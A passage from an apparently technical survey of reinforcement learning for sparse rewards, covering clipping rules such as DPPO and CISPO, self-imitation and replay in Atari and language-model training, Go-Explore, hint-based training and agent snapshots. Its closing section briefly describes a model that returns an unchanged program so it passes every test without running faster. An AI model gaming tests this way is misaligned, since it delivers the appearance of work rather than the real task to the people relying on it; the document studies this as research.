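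A method called TOPR also treats successes and failures differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it ignores the ratio for answers with positive rewards, so a rare success keeps its full weight however far the policy has moved. For answers with negative rewards, it caps the ratio at 1.

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. PPO cuts off a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 because its ratio is 100, although its probability has changed by less than 0.01. Yet PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, because the ratio is 0.81. In its simplest form, DPPO stops pushing the sampled token's probability up or down once it has moved by more than a fixed amount in that direction. With a limit of 0.1, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.11 in one batch, where PPO would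 stop it at 0.012. A token at 0.9 in a wrong answer could fall only to 0.8, where PPO would let it fall to 0.72.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues tested which limit matters for learning speed. They started from GRPO with DAPO's higher upper limit and removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both limits worked best, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but added little speed, which fits the small gain in DAPO's own table. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed, much as Yu and colleagues had feared.

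### Practice in 2026

CISPO did best in the largest comparison of these rules. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for training experiments and fitted a curve to each run to estimate its performance ceiling. In their first tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's rule. After they added their other improvements, switching back to DAPO's rule gave a similar ceiling but slowed progress, lowering the efficiency exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. CISPO was also less sensitive to the choice of limit, and a 100,000-GPU-hour run that used it stayed stable.

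That stability is hard to reconcile with the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw. Numerical precision may explain part of the difference, because Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher precision in both programs, which reduces the mismatch. In Qi and colleagues' larger tests, CISPO collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter model when training did not reuse the internal routing choices the model had made while generating the answers. Not reusing those choices also increases the mismatch.

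*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls PPO's clipping rule the standard practical implementation. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes DAPO's higher clipping limit and resampling as improvements on GRPO, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites Khatri and colleagues' result in support of CISPO.

Support is growing for limits on the change in probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) repeats the objection that ratio limits over-penalise rare, often exploratory tokens. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) reran the small solvable test with a critic and found that training reward collapsed under PPO but stayed stable under DPPO. DPPO also became unstable when the advantages relied partly on the critic's predictions.

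Researchers are already revising DPPO. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* questions its use of one threshold for every position in an answer. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions DPPO's test for whether an update moves the policy further from the one that sampled the data. The test uses the probability ratio of a single token, which may not track the change in the whole distribution.

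## Montezuma's Revenge and self-imitation: replaying the learner's own successes

Clipping rules stop mattering once the learner discards the batch, and a success may not happen again for a long time. In *Self-Imitation Learning*, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained A2C (advantage actor-critic) on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to pick up a key before opening a door. A2C is a standard method that updates a policy and a critic from fresh play. Its best episode in 100,000 steps often included picking up the key, but its average score stayed close to zero, because it kept reaching the key by chance without learning to do so reliably.

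This also kept the learner from finding the next reward. Suppose random play picks up the key in one episode in 20 and, once it has the key, opens the door one time in 20. A learner that reaches the key only by chance opens the door once in 400 episodes on average, while one that always fetches the key opens it once in 20. Oh and colleagues therefore proposed that repeating past successes can be a way to explore.

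### Replaying steps that beat expectations

Their method, *self-imitation learning*, adds a memory to A2C. At the end of each episode, the learner stores every step as a state s, the action a that it took there and the discounted return R that followed. After each ordinary update on fresh play, it draws some stored steps and compares R with V(s), the critic's current estimate of the return from that state. If R is higher, the learner makes the action more likely, in proportion to the excess. Otherwise it ignores the step. It minimises two losses:

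policy loss = −log π(a | s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

critic loss = ½ × max(R − V(s), 0)²

The policy loss gives the REINFORCE update with the critic as baseline, but with negative advantages set to zero. The critic loss raises the value estimate towards the return, so a step stops affecting the updates once the critic's estimate reaches that return.

Suppose the learner picks up the key 100 steps into an episode, for a reward of 1, and dies soon afterwards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the return is 0.37 from the first step and close to 1 just before the key. If the critic predicts 0.02 throughout, the return exceeds the prediction at every step up to the key, so the learner imitates all of those steps, including any detours. After the key, the return is zero, so the learner does not imitate the moves that led to its death.

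The learner also draws steps with a larger excess more often, a technique called *prioritised experience replay*. In the earlier bandit, the returns are 1, 1.1 and 10, and only those above the critic's estimate of 1.039 have any priority. If a memory of 64 episodes contains a single return of 10, that episode is 1.6% of the memory but would make up about 89% of the draws. In their Atari runs, Oh and colleagues raised the priorities to the power 0.6, which would reduce the episode's share of the draws to about half.

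Most of the training data in those runs came from replay. Each round used 80 new steps, five from each of 16 copies of the game, followed by four batches of 512 stored steps. The memory held 100,000 steps, so if it dropped the oldest steps first, a success would remain available for 1,250 rounds.

### Why old successes can keep their full weight

Unlike PPO, self-imitation does not multiply its updates by the probability ratio. Oh and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

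In a deterministic game, a stored return R proves that some sequence of actions earns R after action a. Optimal play must earn at least as much, so Q*(s, a) ≥ R, whichever policy produced the episode. If the learner's estimate of Q* is below R, it is certainly too low. If the estimate is above R, the stored return gives no reason to change it, because better play might have followed the same action. This is why the losses ignore returns below the estimate. (Where chance affects the outcome, one lucky return can exceed Q* and the argument fails.)

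The formal version uses *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus with weight α for keeping the policy varied. In that framework, the policy and critic together define an estimate of Q*:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a | s)

To raise this estimate only when it is below R, the learner minimises ½ × max(R − Q(s, a), 0)². Gradient descent then moves the parameters along

max(R − Q(s, a), 0) × [α ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇V(s)]

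The first term in the brackets updates the policy and the second updates the critic. As α approaches zero, R − Q approaches R − V, which gives the two self-imitation losses, except for their relative weight, which the experimenter sets.

The bound applies only to the action the learner took. Another action might lead to a much higher return, so a learner that keeps imitating a modest success can miss a larger one.

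### Keys, apples and 49 Atari games

Oh and colleagues tested this risk in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key, a door and a treasure in that order. A2C was stuck for a long time on a policy that opened the door but did not collect the treasure. Adding a count-based exploration bonus, which is larger for states the agent has rarely visited, made learning faster. Self-imitation was faster still, with or without the bonus.

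The next experiment added two apples worth 1 point each near the start and gave the agent 50 steps to collect everything. Many agents learned to take only the apples. Only agents that combined self-imitation with the exploration bonus consistently learned the best policy. The bonus made the agent reach the treasure more often, and self-imitation let it learn quickly from those episodes.

The largest test covered 49 Atari games, with 50 million training steps on each. It included a third method that drew old steps with the same priorities but multiplied their updates by probability ratios. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a human expert at 100%.

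| Game or measure | A2C | Replay with probability ratios | Self-imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.8 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| James Bond | 399 | 598 | 311 |
| Star Gunner | 57,372 | 1,108 | 31,309 |
| Median human-normalised score | 96.1% | 46.8% | 138.7% |
| Games above human level | 23 | 18 | 29 |

The key in Montezuma's Revenge is worth 100 points, so A2C's average score of 5.8 means it picked up the key in at most about 6% of episodes. Self-imitation scored higher than A2C on 35 of the 49 games, including 11 of the 14 that researchers classify as hard to explore. It also helped on many easier games, where the learner would get a high score by chance and then learn to repeat it.

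Replay with importance-sampling ratios did worse than no replay. Suppose the policy chose a crucial action with probability 0.2 when it reached the key, and later updates lowered that probability to 0.02. The ratio is then 0.1, so the replayed step gets a tenth of its weight when the policy has almost stopped taking the action. Oh and colleagues suggest that this down-weighting caused the poor result. However, the two replay methods also estimated returns differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio.

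In a separate test on seven hard games, self-imitation scored 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, while three count-based methods scored between 75 and 273. The listed settings for this test and the one where self-imitation scored 1,100 differ only in how strongly the learner corrects for sampling some steps more often than others. The test with the higher score used the weaker correction, which leaves rare successes with more influence. The gap between the two tests was wider on Private Eye, where self-imitation scored 8,684 with the weaker correction and 661 with the stronger one.

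Oh and colleagues also added self-imitation to PPO on six simulated robot tasks, and it improved results on three. When they gave the accumulated reward only every 20 steps, all scores fell, but self-imitation's improvement over plain PPO grew. This fits the idea that replay helps most when good episodes are scarce.

### When there is nothing to replay, or too much

On Venture, the agent never received a positive reward during training, so its memory contained nothing worth imitating. One count-based method scored 1,400 on the same game, because its bonus rewarded new states even when the game paid nothing. Later versions have the same limitation. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) gives faster successes more weight and improves results on 30 manipulation and navigation tasks, but it still depends on the underlying learner to find the first success. (Go-Explore, another approach to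 such games, stores promising states so that the agent can return to them and explore from there.)

On James Bond and Star Gunner, self-imitation learned faster than A2C at first but then got stuck on a worse policy. Using fewer replay updates, or giving them less weight later in training, fixed this and improved the final scores. The right amount of replay therefore varies between games and during training. The published table omits the improved scores because Oh and colleagues used one setting for all the reported results.

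### Mixing whole successful episodes into PPO

The original pattern still appears with newer algorithms. *Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) found that PPO agents in sparse-reward tasks occasionally reached the goal but did not learn from these successes. The paper attributes this to frequent updates on new data, which overwrite the successful behavior.

Chaudhary and colleagues' REPLAY method keeps the ten highest-scoring episodes. At each update, the learner uses a stored episode with probability 0.3 and a fresh one otherwise, and treats both as if the current policy had produced them. (The paper's pseudocode reverses these probabilities, but its description of the experiments gives 0.3 for replay.) Oh and colleagues' method picks out individual steps, whereas REPLAY replays the whole episode, so the learner sees early actions together with the reward they led to. Using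 old episodes without correcting for the change in policy biases the updates, but Chaudhary and colleagues accept this because training remained stable.

In mazes with changing goals, REPLAY learned faster and reached higher rewards than plain PPO and three other methods, including PPO with Oh and colleagues' self-imitation. In 3D arenas where the agent had only a first-person view and was rewarded only for reaching the goal, REPLAY again beat plain PPO, while PPO with Oh and colleagues' self-imitation did worse than plain PPO.

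For tasks with frequent rewards, the MATCH method stores the states of the best episode so far and trains more often on fresh steps that reached similar states, rather than replaying old actions. It performed best in tests when 10% to 30% of training batches used this preference. With a higher share, the learner tended to get stuck with a mediocre policy.

Chaudhary and colleagues give exact scores only for REPLAY combined with an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states. The combination scored 4,363 on Gravitar and 3,589 on Solaris, compared with published scores of 3,906 and 3,282 for the bonus alone. On Venture, where self-imitation without a bonus had scored zero, the bonus alone scored 1,859 and the combination 1,813. The main obstacle on Venture was finding the reward, and replay added nothing once the bonus had led the agent to it.

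### Reusing correct answers in language models

Language-model training makes little use of replay. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as almost entirely on-policy, because new answers are relatively easy to generate and old ones no longer match the current policy. The first reason weakens when the model has to search the web or run programs. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search agent that trains on 128 questions at a time, with eight attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. One batch can require 5120 searches, and the learner uses it for a single update.

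Replay can also give GRPO something to learn from when every new answer in a group is wrong. Adding two stored correct answers to 16 wrong ones makes the average reward 0.11, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong one −0.35.

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this group of 16 fresh and two stored answers. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps, had it answer each question 64 times, and stored the correct answers to questions it got right at least twice. They then restarted training from the original model, with the stored answers mixed in. The second run matched the first run's best accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition by step 135, while the first run had needed 380 steps. Peak accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024 and from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025. Accuracy on AMC 2023, another competition set, rose from 77.0% to 82.2%.

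The faster second run does not reduce the total compute, since it depends on the first run and 64 more answers per question. The stored answers also come from a trained model, which may by then have been able to produce them easily. RLEP shows that a new learner can quickly recover what an earlier one learned, but it is weaker evidence that replay preserves a success the model has found only once. Zhang and colleagues also tried storing wrong answers, which brought no measurable benefit.

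*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stored the model's correct answers to each question during a single training run and retired a question once the model had solved it in every attempt. Half of each training batch came from stored questions, and the method favored those the model solved about half the time. For each of these questions, the model learned from one stored answer and seven new ones. Replay began only after the model's accuracy on a training batch had passed 35%.

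ExGRPO passes the probability ratio r through the function r / (r + 0.1) instead of clipping it. Differentiating this function shows that a token whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value gets about three times the push of a token whose probability is unchanged, whereas with the ordinary ratio it would get a tenth of the push. This reverses the weakness that Oh and colleagues suspected in replay with ratios, and most strengthens the parts of an old success that the model has begun to forget.

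On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO raised average accuracy over six maths benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%. Across five models, the average gain was 3.5 percentage points on maths and 7.6 on other reasoning tests. The method also stabilised training for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved few problems and had collapsed under ordinary training. Replayed correct answers, many of them found early and by luck, gave that model a steady source of reward.

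The gains depended on tuning. When 75% of the batch came from memory, the model did worse than with no replay. Widening or narrowing the preference for questions the model solved about half the time reduced the maths average to 46.2%, less than a point above ordinary training. Shifting the preference to questions with a 25% success rate gave 46.3%, so concentrating on rarer successes did not help.

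ExGRPO also avoids unusual answers. When a question has several stored answers, the learner replays the one with the lowest entropy, meaning the one the current model is least uncertain about. Zhan and colleagues chose this rule because correct answers with higher entropy more often came from faulty reasoning. In one case, repeatedly replaying such answers taught a model to insert invalid blocks of code into maths solutions, an effect they call snowballing. The rule probably reduces such errors, but it also skips a rare correct method when a familiar one is stored.

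### How stored answers go stale

A correction by probability ratios becomes noisier as the policy changes. Ma and colleagues measure this by the *effective sample size*, the number of fresh answers that would be as informative as n stored ones. It equals n / (1 + the variance of the ratio). That variance is at least exp(KL) − 1, where the *KL divergence* measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that wrote the answers. Therefore:

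effective sample size ≤ n × exp(−KL)

The divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.003 per token comes to 3 over a 1000-token answer. At that divergence, 1000 stored answers are worth at most 50 fresh ones. A method that omits the importance ratios avoids the noise they add, but its updates no longer estimate the policy gradient.

Prioritised replay can repeatedly draw an old answer whose high priority no longer reflects its value. Ma and colleagues' FreshPER multiplies each priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is the number of training steps since the model wrote the answer and τ is a constant. If τ is 100, priorities halve about every 69 steps. FreshPER scored 46% higher than on-policy training on a question-answering task with search and 367% higher on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Replay without the age factor consistently lowered performance. The age factor does not depend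 on whether a success has recurred, so a unique success loses priority as fast as a common one.

Wrong answers cause a separate problem. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that old answers still contain useful information after many updates. It traces training collapse to updates that further lower the probability of wrong-answer tokens the policy has already made less likely. Qi and colleagues identified much the same cause.

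Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, give a mathematical reason why replaying the original updates can fail. Let π be the policy that wrote the stored answers, π⁺ the same policy restricted to correct answers, and π̂ the policy in training. For each prompt, the replayed update increases a positive multiple of

−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂)

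The first term pulls the new policy towards the correct answers. The second term, which comes from the baseline, pushes the new policy away from the policy that generated the data. This push is zero while the two policies are identical, but it can amplify any small difference between them.

Sheng and colleagues saved all the answers from a successful MaxRL run and replayed the same updates in the same order, starting from the same model. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100. When the replay used probability ratios, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply. When they instead ignored the rewards and trained the model to imitate every saved answer, right or wrong, it closely followed the original learning curve on four benchmarks.

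Plain imitation is stable because it pulls the model towards the policy that generated the answers, but it does not improve on that policy. When Sheng and colleagues reversed the order of the batches, accuracy rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the early answers. If only one stored answer in a thousand were correct, a perfect imitator would also succeed once in a thousand attempts. To make rare successes common, a learner has to give them more weight than the failures, as self-imitation does.

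### SPEAR: delaying imitation and adding exploration

Replaying only successes removes the push away from the old policy, but every replayed token tends to become more likely. This resembles the committal behavior that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) saw this effect when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve maths problems with a code interpreter. Under plain self-imitation, the model overfitted to its few early successes, its entropy collapsed, and it did not develop the habit of using the interpreter.

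SPEAR stores up to 2048 attempts with positive advantages. The memory usually fills within two or three training steps, after which the learner replays its contents and empties it. This keeps the data recent, but each success gets only one round of replay. In tests on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, enlarging the memory improved performance up to a point, beyond which performance fell as older attempts accumulated and replay became less frequent.

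GRPO has no critic to indicate when a stored success has become ordinary, so SPEAR uses the median of recent group averages. It subtracts this median from the stored reward to get a new advantage, and keeps the attempt only if both the original and new advantages are positive. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, ignoring smaller bonuses. If the median group succeeds 10% of the time, its average reward is −0.8 and a stored success has an advantage of 1.8. At a success rate of 80%, the advantage falls to 0.4. The same median applies to every task, so a lone success on a hard task gets no more weight than a routine one.

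SPEAR also increases the weight on replay gradually from 0 to 1 over the first 100 to 300 steps, and a quarter of the way through that period the weight is still only 0.15. This gives the model time to try different approaches before it commits to one, but the earliest successes, often the rarest, have almost no influence when replayed. To slow the loss of entropy further, SPEAR leaves out up to 2% of tokens, chosen at random from those whose updates would reduce entropy most.

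A temporary bonus encouraged exploration by giving the model 0.1 for each valid use of a tool, up to a total of 1. In the maths runs, the bonus faded to zero over the first 200 steps. Without it, the model ran into so many coding errors that it stopped using the interpreter. With a permanent bonus, it made so many calls that it ran out of space before answering.

Qin and colleagues measured the effect of replay with and without the bonus. They trained the two smaller models in the table with GRPO, and the 32-billion-parameter model with a stronger version that included DAPO's higher clipping limit.

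| Model and test | No replay | Self-imitation | Self-imitation and tool bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 54.0% | 56.9% | 60.1% |

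Replay accounted for most of the improvement on WebShop, but less than a third on ALFWorld. In all four maths configurations Qin and colleagues tested, self-imitation alone slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 and raised it on AIME 2025. They suggest that imitating answers with many tool calls made the model call tools too often, which destabilised training. Adding the temporary bonus improved both scores in every configuration.

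The gains were smaller where the starting method was already strong. Added to the best baseline with a 7-billion-parameter model, SPEAR raised success on ALFWorld from 94.0% to 94.7% and on WebShop from 81.8% to 85.7%. The maths results show the same pattern as the grid with apples, where self-imitation worked reliably only when the learner also had an incentive to explore.

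## Go-Explore: returning to a rare state and practising the route

Self-imitation needs a first success to replay, so it scored zero on Venture. When ordinary play never earns a reward, researchers usually add an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A typical count-based bonus is 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The exact same screen seldom recurs in a video game, so the program has to group similar screens or estimate how familiar each one is. *Random network distillation* estimates familiarity by training one network to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is usually larger on unfamiliar screens, so it serves as the bonus.

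By early 2019, the best methods of this kind averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, but random network distillation had solved the first level in only 10% of its runs. None of these methods had scored above zero on Pitfall, an Atari game with 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms and many small penalties. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) attributed these results to two failures.

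In *detachment*, the learner loses track of a promising place. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one and then wanders into the east one. By the time it finishes the east maze, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze, and the route there no longer earns it a bonus because it is familiar. In *derailment*, the learner tries to return to a promising place but fails because the random actions it takes to explore also take it off the route. If the route requires 100 exact actions and the learner gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it arrives in only 0.6% of attempts.

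Both failures prevent a learner from collecting bonuses that are still available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that even a learner that collects the largest possible bonus may miss what matters. Its example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank, and playing with the display, which shows random digits and colors when buttons are pressed. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by playing with it.

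A count-based bonus favours playing, because the display produces more varied observations. Over 64 steps, the bonuses add up to about 23 for an agent that plays and 15 for one that inspects. Viteri and colleagues proved that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. The same is true of two bonuses for observations that are hard to predict. Rewarding the agent for the total information it gains about how the environment works avoids the problem if there are finitely many possibilities, the agent gives each some initial probability, and it does not discount later information. These results concern ideal policies, so they do not predict how often trained agents make the mistake.

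### An archive of places to start from

Go-Explore stores promising states in an archive, so a change in the policy cannot erase them. It groups similar screens into *cells*. The simplest version does this by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of gray. At first, the archive contains only the start of the game.

The program then picks a cell at random, favoring those it has seldom visited. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) gives each cell a weight of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. A cell visited in 99 rounds has a tenth of the weight of a new one, but its weight never reaches zero.

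The program returns to the chosen cell by restoring a saved game state, so random actions can't stop it from getting there. From there it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95% of the time so that the character tends to keep moving in one direction. For every new cell it reaches, it saves the game state, the score and the full list of actions that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one. This phase uses no neural network.

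Restoring a saved state means that the program does not have to repeat a lucky step. In the earlier example of the key and the door, each a one-in-20 chance, saving the state just after the key cuts the average number of attempts needed to reach the door from 400 to about 40. For five such steps in a row, saving after each one cuts the average from 3.2 million to 100. These figures assume that the program always restarts from the furthest point, but in practice it also uses attempts on dead ends.

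The later paper tested the archive against a count-based bonus on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO with the bonus used the same cells but found no reward in 2 billion frames, while Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves within 20 million. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the bonus's failure to derailment, since the arm earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. However, only Go-Explore could restore the simulator to a saved state, so the test does not show how much the archive would have helped without that ability.

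### Can the learner do it again?

The first phase finds a high-scoring route, but the route is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. The game is deterministic during exploration, so a jump that clears an enemy by one frame succeeds every time. If the timing changed slightly, the same jump could fail.

The second phase, *robustification*, trains a policy to repeat the success under random disturbances. The game waits for up to 30 frames before starting, and it sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the policy chose. Training begins near the end of the stored route, where the remaining reward is only a few steps away. Each time the policy scores at least as well as the route from the current starting point, that point moves slightly earlier, until the policy can play from the beginning. The policy is rewarded for scoring points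 rather than for copying the route, so it can skip the route's detours.

Some routes were much easier to reproduce than others. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, training from a single route through the first level worked in 40% of attempts. With ten routes from separate runs, it worked in all five attempts. On Pitfall, the best full-length routes averaged about 70,000 points, but no policy learned to reproduce them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this was because some places in the game look alike but require different actions. When they cut the routes to about half their length, worth about 36,000 points, training succeeded. The resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, so they had learned to play far past the end of the routes they practised.

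The later paper reports scores from both phases for eleven games. The trained policy scored higher than the exploration phase on seven and lower on three. The largest drop was on Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. On Venture the score fell from 3,074 to 2,281, which was still almost twice the human average. A drop could mean that part of the original score depended on lucky timing, or only that training fell short.

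Exploring a deterministic game can also fill the archive with routes that no policy could repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a busy highway, either directly or by a longer but safe bridge. In a deterministic simulator, the agent eventually finds a gap in the traffic, and this shorter route replaces the bridge as the best one. Every route passed to the second phase may then cross through traffic. Keeping some slower routes would help, if the archive still contains them.

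### Scores on two Atari games

The table gives average scores under random disturbances. The versions with game knowledge define cells by the character's room and position and, for Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys it holds.

| Method | Game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | – | 11,618 | 0 |
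| Go-Explore, 2019 | No | 43,763 | No reward found |
| Go-Explore, later paper | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, later paper | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Version that learns to return | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These scores were far above earlier results, and 1.7 million exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. Much of the improvement depended on the choice of cells, since using game knowledge to define them multiplied the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 15 in 2019 and by 40 in the later paper. Most of the earlier algorithms also had a harder task, because they had to cope with random disturbances throughout training.

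### When nobody can restore the state

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether a learner should be allowed to restore saved states, since a physical robot cannot go back to the moment before it dropped a cup. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most robots train in simulators anyway, because real-world training is slow and can damage them. If only the final policy has to cope with randomness, they see no reason to avoid a deterministic simulator while searching for a solution.

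For settings without a simulator, the later paper also tests a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by following the stored route one cell at a time. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route, or any of the nine after it, and 3 for reaching the last. Successful attempts to get past difficult obstacles are rare at first, so the method also uses self-imitation to learn from them. If the policy gets stuck, the method gradually makes its actions more random.

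This version beat earlier algorithms on both games without restoring any states, although it used game knowledge and scored well below the version that restored them. The policy also helped with exploration, and by the end of training it had found about four times as many new cells as random actions had. Because the game is random throughout, the learner can discover early that it reached a cell only by luck. But some states, such as holding a pair of aces in poker, can't be reached reliably by any sequence of actions.

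### Starting a language model partway through an answer

When a language model is only writing text, its state is the text so far, so we can easily return it to an earlier point by giving it part of an answer and asking for the rest. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) has the model write an answer, finds the points where it was least certain of the next token, and samples several new endings from each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 40.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.1% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths did not improve on that test. The two methods used different amounts of computation. Both also skipped prompts on which every attempt failed, so the experiment gives little evidence about problems the model never solves.

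Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried to use hints to help a model solve those problems. They chose maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of a human-written solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. Half of the training prompts for these problems included that opening and told the model to continue from it, while the other half contained only the problem. The model trained on its own continuations, never on the hint text.

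The next table shows results on the hard problems, with and without easy problems added to the training set. The test prompts contained no hints.

| Training problems | Pass@1, no hints in training | Pass@1, hints | Pass@16, no hints in training | Pass@16, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

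The untrained model had a pass@16 of 7.4%, so ordinary training helped considerably even without hints. When Qu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until the model succeeded once by chance, after which it learned quickly. When they added easy problems, the model improved on the problems it could already solve but made much less progress on the others, an effect the paper calls *ray interference*. Hints prevented most of this interference by giving the model some successes on the hard problems from the start.

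The model had trained on these same problems, so memorised answers could partly explain higher scores. On HMMT 2025, a separate maths competition, adding hints to the mixture with 1000 easy problems raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%. On the easier AIME 2025, pass@1 hardly changed.

Other ways to use the solutions or encourage exploration did worse. Training the model to imitate the full human solutions gave a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard problems. An entropy bonus made the model's output increasingly random but did not help it solve more problems.

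Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because the model often restates and reconsiders the early steps, which takes it through lines of reasoning it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

*GHPO* (2025) used hints on problems where GRPO kept failing. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the hint's strength depending on whether all the answers in a group receive the same reward. These methods need someone to have solved the problem already. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) instead takes its openings from the model's own rare successes, which it finds by sampling many answers before training. It reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest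 alternative, even counting the compute used for sampling, and its final reward was three times as high. It still needs at least one correct answer to start from.

### Saved machine states for coding agents

When a language model works as a coding agent, the state also includes files, installed programs and databases, so restoring the text is not enough. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved complete snapshots of the agent's machine and let new agents continue from promising ones. They used this only to search at test time and did not train the model. On five tasks with five runs each, restarting from scratch solved 17 of 25 runs, while restoring snapshots solved 6 with the same token budget.

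The restored agents often continued to edit around a mistake in the snapshot instead of reconsidering it. They also had to work out what the previous agent had been doing. One restored agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000. The program chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which were poor indicators of progress. The Atari archive had an advantage because a new room or a higher score is easier to recognise than a half-correct program.

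Snapshots did help on a task that Graviet and Shah designed so that progress was stored in a database. Agents that started from the snapshot solved it in four of five runs, and those that started without the database never did. The researchers chose the snapshot themselves, so the test shows that restoring a good state helps, but not that a program can find one. Graviet works for Daytona, whose software made the snapshots, so the unfavorable result on the other tasks is more convincing.

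*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) addresses the lost understanding by letting an agent rewind its environment while keeping what it learned from the attempts it abandoned. *Learning to Explore* (2026) addresses the need for snapshots by training agents to undo their own steps, using examples in which a stronger model's action restored the previous state.

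## Speeding up programs: when copying the input beats a rare improvement

A language model asked to make a program faster can always return the program unchanged. The copy passes every test but runs no faster. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used this task to study what happens when a safe, mediocre answer competes with rare answers that are much better.

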